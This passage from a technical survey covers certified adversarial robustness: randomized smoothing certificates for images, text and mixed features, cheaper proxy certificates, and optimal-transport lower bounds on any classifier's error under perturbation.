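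With Gaussian noise on the pixels, the theorem covers attacks of limited average length. Kumar and colleagues tested an undefended network by finding a small perturbation that fooled it on each image, then using only those shorter than a chosen cutoff. The noisy classifier's certified accuracy was well above the undefended network's accuracy under this attack. The colour comparisons were less demanding, because the undefended networks faced random shifts rather than the worst ones. The 2023 version added results on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

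The theorem also works in the opposite direction, from altered images to clean ones. "Unlearnable" data sets contain small changes meant to make any classifier trained on them fail on clean images. If each image has changed by at most ε, a noisy classifier's accuracy on held-out altered images gives a lower bound on its accuracy on clean ones. In the experiment, the two accuracies were similar, but the noise made both much lower. The proof requires the altered images to be independent of one another, so the experiment used an attack that alters each image separately instead of the original attack, which optimizes all the changes together.

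### Deleting words at random

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, but randomly deleting words can also make the distributions around two texts overlap. Suppose two messages differ in one word, and the classifier deletes each word independently with probability q. With probability q it deletes the differing word, and the remaining words then have the same distribution for both messages. The TV between the distributions of the shortened messages is therefore at most 1 − q. If r words differ, it is at most 1 − q^r.

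*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for combinations of insertions, deletions and replacements. For a fixed q, the bounds for each kind of edit alone take the forms below. The last column gives the largest number of edits that leaves the vote above ½ when q = 0.9 and p = 0.8.

| Edit by the adversary | Lower bound on the vote | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|
| Insert r words | q^r × p | 4 |
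| Delete r words | 1 − (1 − p)/q^r | 8 |
| Replace r words | p − (1 − q^r) | 3 |

A deletion rate of 0.9 leaves the base classifier only a tenth of the words, which may be enough for a long article but not for a short message. Huang and colleagues therefore let the rate depend on the length of the text. An adversary who inserts a word then also changes the rate slightly, so the distributions of what remains of the original and altered texts differ even when the inserted word is deleted.

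Solving a bounded knapsack problem gives a bound. The items are the deletion patterns, each with one probability under the original text and another under the edited text. The worst base classifier gives the winning label to the patterns with the lowest ratio of edited-text probability to original-text probability, until their total probability under the original text reaches the required amount. Patterns that keep the same number of words have the same ratio, so a program can treat them as one group.

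In tests on four language tasks, the variable rate increased the median number of texts within the certified region by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Because the number of texts grows very quickly with each edit, an increase of that size takes only about five more word replacements for a 100-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000.

### Categories, and categories mixed with numbers

For a categorical feature, the classifier can replace the value at random. Suppose the feature is one of five colours, and the noise keeps the true colour with probability 0.6 and changes it to each of the others with probability 0.1. Now suppose an adversary changes red to blue.

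| Colour after noise | Probability from red | Probability from blue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| Three other colours | 0.3 in total | 0.3 in total | 1 |
| Blue | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |

TV is 0.5, so the TV bound can't certify any input, even one with a vote of 1. Finding the exact worst case for a vote of 0.95 is another fractional knapsack problem, solved by filling A in order of the ratio. Red supplies 0.6 of the vote, the three other colours supply 0.3, and half of the blue outcomes supply the remaining 0.05. After the attack, these parts have probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, so the vote is at least 0.7. The base classifier can produce this worst case if it also uses other features.

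Delattre and colleagues consider inputs that combine categories and numbers. Suppose the adversary in this example may also move a numerical input by 0.25, and the classifier adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to that input. The change of colour alone could reduce the vote from 0.95 to 0.70, and the numerical move alone could reduce it to 0.874. These losses total 0.326, which would leave 0.624, but the joint attack could reduce the vote to 0.585. Adding separately certified losses therefore overstates robustness. Applying the two bounds one after the other is valid but gives at most 0.510.

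The joint worst case is again found by sorting outcomes by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the attack makes them. Because the noises are independent, the ratio for a pair of outcomes is the product of the categorical and numerical ratios. Gaussian noise gives this product a continuous range of values, so A never has to include only part of an outcome. A program finds the one cutoff ratio at which A has the required probability before the attack, then computes its probability after the attack.

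On census data with numerical and categorical features, Delattre and colleagues certified more than 30% of examples at a numerical radius of 1.9 when the adversary could not change any categories. When it could change two, no certificate extended beyond 0.75. They also tested a safety filter on 400 pairs of text and image that it classified as harmless separately but unsafe together. On 100 of these pairs, the average image radius was 3.99 for attacks on the image alone and 3.76 when the adversary could also add one token (a word or part of a word).

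Those radii depend on an unusual voting rule. The filter flags a pair if the share of noisy copies judged unsafe exceeds 4.6 × 10^−5, so one unsafe answer among 10,000 copies puts the share above the threshold. At σ = 1, an image flagged in half of its copies has a radius of 3.91 under this rule and 0 under a majority vote. Noise made the filter less accurate on clean data, mainly because random replacement can change the meaning of the text.

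Sorting outcomes becomes impractical when the noise applies to a training set. Rose and Oprea consider adversaries who alter training examples as well as the input. Their defence trains on random samples of the data with added noise. Choosing k of n examples with replacement gives n^k possible samples. Rose and Oprea therefore replace the exact likelihood ratios with upper bounds on divergences, which they compute for each source of noise and then combine.

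### Model calls, confidence and lost accuracy

A developer cannot compute the vote exactly and has to estimate it by running the base classifier on many noisy copies of the input. The certificate must therefore use a lower confidence limit in place of p, usually the Clopper–Pearson limit, which comes from the exact binomial distribution. If 800 of 1,000 copies receive the winning label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.76, and the radius for σ = 0.5 falls from 0.42 to 0.35.

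Even if all n copies agree, the limit is only 0.001^(1/n), so the number of copies caps the radius.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

For the safety filter, processing 10,000 copies of each example took about 156 seconds on an H100 graphics processor when only the image could change, and about 500 seconds for the joint certificates.

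The cap can be too low to cover attacks that change every pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by up to 8/255, the limit in the earlier experiments by Le and colleagues, moves the image a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, no image can get a Euclidean certificate that covers all these attacks.

A larger σ raises the cap but makes the base classifier's task harder. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) observes that no single σ does well at both small and large radii. The developer can't simply choose the best σ for each input, because the derivation assumes clouds of equal width. In 3,072 dimensions, a noise vector with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35. Raising σ to 0.55 increases the length to about 30.5, so the two clouds barely overlap even if they have the same centre.

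Sun and colleagues solve this problem with a second smoothed classifier that sets σ. Its certificate guarantees that σ stays the same within some radius, and the final certified radius is the smaller of that radius and the main classifier's. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher in relative terms than with earlier input-dependent methods. Inference took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

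Networks trained only on clean images usually do badly on noisy ones. A developer can train the base classifier on noisy images or remove the noise before classification. The certificate still holds after denoising, because the denoiser and the classifier together form another base classifier. But Hedayatnia and colleagues show that the denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that the difference between the denoised and clean images grew with σ. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on. They trained it on the noise that confused it most and reported higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

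The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. Without noise, the base classifier may be wrong at x even when it labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly. The certificate also shows only that the vote's winner stays the same, so it counts towards certified accuracy only if that winner is the correct label.

### Replacing most certificates with a cheap test

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the number of model calls by accepting a small rate of false approvals. Their proxy certificate approves an input if the base classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The developer sets the threshold in advance:

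1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled clean inputs and run the full certificate on each.
2. Keep the inputs that the certificate rejects, since only these can lead to a false approval.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves noisy copies of these inputs rarely enough.

To keep the false-approval rate at or below 5% under an attack of radius r, the rate on clean inputs must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.4% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. The method adds one false approval to the count as a safety margin, so reaching 0.08% requires about 1,200 clean inputs even if the proxy makes no mistakes on them, but the experiments used 200 to 500.

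The table shows results for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. An input counts as approved whether or not its label is correct.

| Radius | Approved, full certificate | Approved, proxy | Certified accuracy, full | Certified accuracy, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | not available | 41.1% | not available |

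The full certificate uses 2,000 model calls per image. The proxy uses 51, one for the approval and 50 to choose the label, which is 39 times fewer. Another variant uses a single call for both. The developer can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. At radius 0.14, this combination approves 72.4% of images and uses 829 calls per image on average, 2.4 times fewer than the full certificate alone.

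More computation during calibration recovers some of the lost approvals. With a vision transformer at radius 0.5, the full certificate approved 68.4% of images and the proxy 37.5%. Using 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image raised the proxy's approval rate to 49.8%, still with only one call per test image. The method also works for text, but its approvals fall quickly there too. On news articles with two inserted tokens, the full certificate approved 77.9% and the proxy 45.2%.

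The developer saves computation but gives up the guarantee for each individual input. The 5% limit applies to the average over clean inputs and calibration sets, so the rate can be higher for a particular class or an unlucky calibration set. In one set of tests with the vision transformer, the rate was 5.8% at radius 0. The limit is also a percentage of all inputs, not just the approved ones. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, false approvals amounting to 5% of all inputs would be about one approval in eleven.

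The limit holds for any attack that moves each input by at most r, so it covers every shifted distribution in the W∞ ball of that radius. It does not cover a change in the mix of clean inputs. If that happens, Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend running the full certificate on a few recent clean inputs and setting the threshold again. The limit also requires that the adversary not know the noise the classifier will draw, so each query needs fresh noise.

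## The lowest error any classifier can reach under perturbation

A high adversarial error may be due to a flaw in the classifier, or the problem may be hard for every classifier. If an adversary can turn a spam message and a harmless message into the same text, no filter can classify both correctly.

Suppose two classes are equally likely, and let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of their inputs. Without an adversary, the lowest error any classifier can reach is the Bayes error, ½(1 − TV(P₀, P₁)). This follows from the limit of ½(1 + TV) on telling two sources apart. An adversary who may move each input by up to ε tries to make the two classes look alike, and the TV that remains between the moved classes sets the new limit:

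lowest adversarial error at radius ε = ½(1 − D(2ε))

D(2ε) is the smallest probability that a coupling of P₀ and P₁ can place on pairs more than 2ε apart. It is a point on the displacement curve, computed here between two classes instead of between a clean and a shifted distribution. The distance is 2ε because both inputs in a pair can each move by up to ε and meet halfway. At ε = 0, D is the TV between the classes and the formula gives the Bayes error.

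### Strassen's theorem and the two halves of the proof

The adversary's half of the proof shows that no classifier can do better than the formula.

1. Take a coupling of P₀ and P₁ that pairs as much probability as possible at distances of at most 2ε. This is a share 1 − D(2ε) of each class.
2. Move both inputs in each of these pairs to the point halfway between them, and leave the other inputs alone.
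3. Whichever label a classifier gives the halfway point, it is wrong about one input of the pair. Its error is therefore at least ½(1 − D(2ε)).

The other half needs a classifier that reaches this error. Strassen's theorem, which is behind the event form of the displacement curve, supplies one:

D(2ε) = the largest value, over all closed sets A, of P₁(A) − P₀(A_2ε)

Here A_2ε contains every point within 2ε of A. Take a set A that attains the maximum, and let the classifier answer 1 at every point within ε of A and 0 everywhere else. An input of class 1 that starts in A can't leave the region where the answer is 1. An input of class 0 that starts outside A_2ε can't enter it. The classifier can err only on the remaining inputs, so its adversarial error is at most

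½(1 − P₁(A)) + ½P₀(A_2ε) = ½(1 − D(2ε))

Pydi and Jog base their proof on Strassen's theorem. They also show that the lowest error is ½, no better than guessing, exactly when W∞(P₀, P₁) is at most 2ε. The Markov bound on D gives a lower bound of ½(1 − (W_p(P₀, P₁)/2ε)^p) on the error, which they consider too loose for most practical uses.

An example in Pydi and Jog's 2021 journal article, and in the 2019 version, has the wrong radius. Class 1 is entirely at 0, and class 0 is uniform between 0 and 1. Both versions give a lowest error of 3/8 at radius 3/4. But at that radius the adversary can merge inputs up to 2ε = 1.5 apart, and every input of class 0 is within 1 of the point 0, so the classes can be merged completely and the lowest error is ½. The value 3/8 is correct at radius 3/8, where the adversary can merge only the inputs of class 0 up to 0.75. At that radius, the example still shows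 that a limit on the average move can allow a stronger attack than the same limit on every move, because average moves of 1/4 in each class are enough to merge the classes completely.

### When a best attack and a best classifier exist

The proof assumes that an optimal coupling and an optimal set exist. An optimal coupling exists if the adversary may move inputs by any distance up to and including ε. Excluding moves of exactly ε can change the lowest error. For example, if one class is at 0 and the other at 1, the lowest error at ε = 0.5 is ½, but it would be 0 if every move had to be shorter than 0.5.

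*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* proves that some classifier attains the lowest error on any complete, separable metric space if the set of points the adversary can reach from each input is nonempty and closed, and does not suddenly grow when the input moves slightly. Kim and Kwon note that a best classifier and a best attack both exist for several classes in Euclidean space, even with a hard limit on how far the attack can move an input.

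Constructing the best classifier can still be difficult. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) give a formula for it in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, but they have to assume that the result is measurable. A continuous cost of moving inputs guarantees measurability, while a hard limit on how far inputs can move needs a separate argument.

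### Pairs that have nowhere to meet

Step 2 of the adversary's half uses a point halfway between two inputs, which a finite set of inputs may not contain. Suppose inputs must be whole numbers and ε is 0.5. The inputs 2 and 3 are only 2ε apart, but the adversary can't change either one to another whole number, so it can't make them identical. Similarly, two valid computer files may differ by two edits while every file one edit from both is invalid.

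On such a set, the adversary can merge a pair only if both members can reach a common point. The formula then needs to replace D(2ε) with the smallest probability, over all couplings, of a pair that has no common reachable point. Keeping D(2ε) can make the supposed lower bound too high. Ordinary images with 256 brightness levels don't have this problem at a radius of 8/255, because any two pixel values up to 16 levels apart have a level within 8 of both.

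*Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption* (Dohmatob, 2020) covers attacks that no distance describes, such as erasing pixels. The attack model specifies which inputs the adversary may replace with which others, and an optimal transport problem over these allowed replacements gives a lower bound on any classifier's error. Dohmatob warns that the bound may not be exact.

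For attacks limited by distance, Dohmatob's formula uses a threshold of ε instead of 2ε. The formula still gives a valid lower bound, because the adversary can move one input onto another within ε of it. Dohmatob also says the bound is exact in spaces where every pair of points has a midpoint, but this requires a threshold of 2ε. If the classes are at 0 and 1.5 and the radius ε is 1, a threshold of ε gives a bound of 0, but the true lowest error is ½ because the adversary can move both inputs to 0.75.

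### Matching one class with the other

For a dataset with k examples of each class, a matching algorithm computes the lowest error exactly:

1. Link each example of class 0 to every example of class 1 with which it shares a reachable point. In Euclidean space, these are the examples within 2ε.
2. Find the largest set of links in which no example appears twice. Call its size m.
3. The lowest adversarial error on the dataset is m/(2k).

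Suppose class 0 has half of its probability at 0 and half at 2, and class 1 has half at 3 and half at 6. The radius is 0.5, so linked inputs can be at most 1 apart. The input at 0 is 3 and 6 away from the class 1 inputs, and the input at 2 is 1 and 4 away. Only 2 and 3 are linked, so m is 1, k is 2 and the lowest error is 0.25.

The adversary reaches this value by moving both 2 and 3 to 2.5. A classifier reaches it by predicting 1 for every value of 2.5 or more, since it then errs only on the input that started at 2. The formula gives the same value, because half of the probability must be matched in pairs more than 1 apart.

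The lowest error changes at only two radii:

| Radius | Largest matching | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | 0 |
| 0.5 to just below 2 | 2 with 3 | 0.25 |
| 2 or more | 0 with 3, and 2 with 6 | 0.5 |

A radius of 1.5 adds a second link, from 0 to 3, but this link doesn't help the adversary because both links use the example at 3.

The König–Egerváry theorem is the finite counterpart of Strassen's theorem. It states that the largest matching has as many links as the smallest set of examples that includes at least one end of every link. A classifier can accept errors on that set and be right on all the other examples, because no two of them from different classes can be perturbed to the same point.

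If the classes aren't equally likely, a maximum flow replaces the matching, and the total flow between the classes is the lowest error. If 10% of files are harmful, the lowest error can't exceed 10%, because a classifier that passes every file has that error. Kim and Kwon call the general version optimal partial transport, since some probability in the larger class is left unmatched.

### Two normal distributions

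The lowest error can be calculated without a dataset when the distributions are known. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* does this for two normal distributions with the same covariance and means μ and −μ. If every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and distance is Euclidean, the best attack moves the two distributions straight towards each other. The lowest error, which a linear classifier attains, is Φ(ε − ‖μ‖) until the means meet at ε = ‖μ‖, and ½ for any larger ε.

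If the adversary may instead change every coordinate by up to ε, it can remove all information about the class from any coordinate whose mean is no larger than ε in absolute value. For example, if one coordinate has means of ±1 and 100 others have means of ±0.2, an adversary with ε = 0.2 can do this to all 100 weaker coordinates.

| Classifier | Clean error | Adversarial error at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
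| Best without an adversary, using all coordinates | 1.3% | 36.0% |
| Best against the adversary, using the strong coordinate | 15.9% | 21.2% |

No classifier can get its adversarial error below 21.2%, and the classifier that reaches this limit loses much of its clean accuracy. Dohmatob makes the related point that the classifier with the best clean accuracy can have an adversarial error above the lowest achievable one.

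### The first calculations on images

Earlier theories of adversarial examples mostly assumed that a classifier makes some mistakes on unperturbed inputs, and showed that in high dimensions many inputs lie close to a misclassified one. They gave no lower bound on the error under perturbation for a classifier with a clean error of 0. The papers of 2019 and 2020 removed the need for this assumption, and two of them applied the transport formula to standard image datasets.

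*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* used classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images per class. Pydi and Jog used classes 3 and 5 of the same datasets and of SVHN, with 5,000 images per class for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN.

| Study | Images | Radius | Lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* | Classes 3 and 7 | Below 0.5 per pixel | Almost always 0 |
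| *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* | Classes 3 and 7 | 0.5 per pixel | 50% |
| Pydi and Jog | CIFAR-10, classes 3 and 5 | 40/255 per pixel | 0 |
| Pydi and Jog | CIFAR-10, classes 3 and 5 | Euclidean distance of 3 | 0 |

The bound jumps to 50% at a radius of 0.5 per pixel because brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. At a smaller radius ε, the adversary cannot make two images identical if even one pixel differs by more than 2ε.

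The bounds rose more gradually under Euclidean distance. The 2019 study compared them with the performance of networks trained on attacked images. The networks' errors under attack exceeded the lower bounds, and the gap widened with the radius. Training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Without attacks, the networks correctly classified 99.9% of images from the first two sets and 97% from CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks might have raised the networks' measured errors.

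### Three or more classes

With several classes, the adversary can try to bring inputs from all of them to one point. At each point, the best classifier chooses the class with the most probability there. The adversary therefore looks for the moves that minimize the sum of these largest probabilities:

lowest error = 1 − the minimum, over all moves of at most ε, of Σ max_i P̃_i(x)

P̃_i(x) is the joint probability of class i and input x after the adversary moves the inputs. García Trillos and García Trillos call the adversary's problem a generalized barycentre problem because the adversary seeks one distribution close to all the classes.

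With three or more classes, the lowest error can't always be found by comparing the classes two at a time. Suppose three equally likely classes are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. An adversary can move any two classes to the same point with a radius of 0.5, but moving all three to the same point takes a radius of about 0.577, the distance from each corner to the centre. At a radius of 0.55, the adversary splits each class equally between the midpoints of the two sides that meet at its corner, and the lowest error is ½. At 0.6, it moves all three classes to the centre and the lowest error rises to 2/3, although every two-class comparison gives ½ at both radii.

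At 0.55, the classifier also has to answer at random to reach the lowest error. At each midpoint it chooses between the two nearby classes with equal probability, so it is right half of the time. A classifier with fixed answers has an adversarial error of at least 2/3, because any two classes share a midpoint and it can therefore protect at most one class. With two classes, fixed answers are always enough to reach the lowest error.

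Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, compute the exact limit for a dataset with a linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities q_v with which the classifier is right on each example v under attack. For every group of examples from different classes that share a reachable point, the q_v must sum to at most 1. The program maximizes the average of q_v, weighted by the probability of each example. (For a three-class example like the triangle, the paper prints the resulting accuracies as losses.)

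Ten classes with 5,000 examples each have about 10^37 possible groups, so Dai and colleagues leave out groups above a chosen size. Removing these constraints can raise the program's estimate of the accuracy but never lower it, so the program still gives a valid lower bound on the error. For the triangle at radius 0.6, using only pairs gives a bound of 1/2 instead of 2/3.

In experiments, the truncated program ran much faster, and an upper bound from graph theory confirmed that its result was close to the exact limit at commonly used radii. Combining the limits of separate two-class problems gave a very loose bound. The gap between the error of trained networks and the limit was much larger than earlier work had found for two classes.

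García Trillos and García Trillos extended the theory in October 2025 from classification error to other losses, including cross-entropy. Any lower bound on the error is also a lower bound on cross-entropy, because −ln v is at least 1 − v for any probability v given to the correct label. In the example with inputs at 0, 2, 3 and 6, this bound is 0.25. The lowest possible cross-entropy is ½ ln 2, about 0.347, because the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of ½ at 2.5. Their experiments gave tighter bounds for cross-entropy than the older method. For a finite dataset, the calculation is a convex optimization problem, and leaving out large groups of classes still produces valid lower bounds.

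### Why a limit of zero on a dataset is weak evidence

At radii that developers commonly use, the lower bound on error for a set of photographs is often 0. At 8/255, for example, the adversary can turn two photographs into the same image only if they differ by at most 16 brightness steps in every pixel. Few photographs of different objects are that similar. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* takes low bounds as a sign that robust classification is possible at those radii. But the bound applies to the dataset, and the limit for the distribution it came from may be much higher.

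The gap between a dataset's lower bound and the true distribution's can be as large as possible. Suppose both classes have the same distribution, uniform over images with 784 independent pixels, so that no classifier can have an error below ½ even without an adversary. Two images from this distribution are typically about 11.4 apart, and two samples of 2,000, one from each class, will almost certainly contain no pair within 8 of each other, so the dataset's lower bound at a Euclidean radius of 4 is 0.

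The classifier that reaches zero error under attack has only memorized the dataset. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that when no perturbation can be larger than ε, the adversarial loss doesn't depend on a classifier's answers at points farther than ε from the data. New photographs are usually farther away than that, so a classifier can give them any label and still be the best one for the dataset. If a trained network makes many mistakes under attack and the lowest possible error on the dataset is 0, a developer can't tell whether better training would help.

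With two classes and enough data, the lowest error on the dataset approaches the lowest error for the distribution at almost every radius, but in high dimensions the convergence can be as slow as it is for W∞. Exceptions occur at radii where the lowest error jumps, as it does from 1/3 to 2/3 in Kim and Kwon's example with three classes. They also show that when a sequence of distributions approaches P, the lowest error for P can be higher than the value their lowest errors approach, but not lower.

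A positive limit on a dataset is much stronger evidence about the distribution than a limit of 0. The best classifier for the distribution has at least as high an adversarial error on the dataset as the dataset's own best classifier. By Hoeffding's inequality, the first classifier's error on 4,000 independent images exceeds its true error by at most about 1.9 percentage points, at 95% confidence. A limit of 10% on the dataset then implies that every classifier has an adversarial error of at least about 8.1% on the distribution, however many pixels the images have.

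Pydi and Jog tried to avoid lower bounds of zero by replacing each image with a Gaussian distribution centered on it. They first matched the images of the two classes, then used the exact solution for two Gaussians within each matched pair. The widest Gaussians they used had a standard deviation equal to half the mean distance between images of different classes. For CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 3, this raised the lower bound on the error from 0 to 25%.

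They justify the clouds by noting that developers often add Gaussian noise to training images, but these clouds are very wide. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noise vector is about 28 times as long as the mean distance between images of different classes. Even without an adversary, no classifier can get below 15.9% error on two clouds whose centres are that mean distance apart. Much of the 25% therefore comes from the noise, and the bound applies to these noisy images, not the original photographs.
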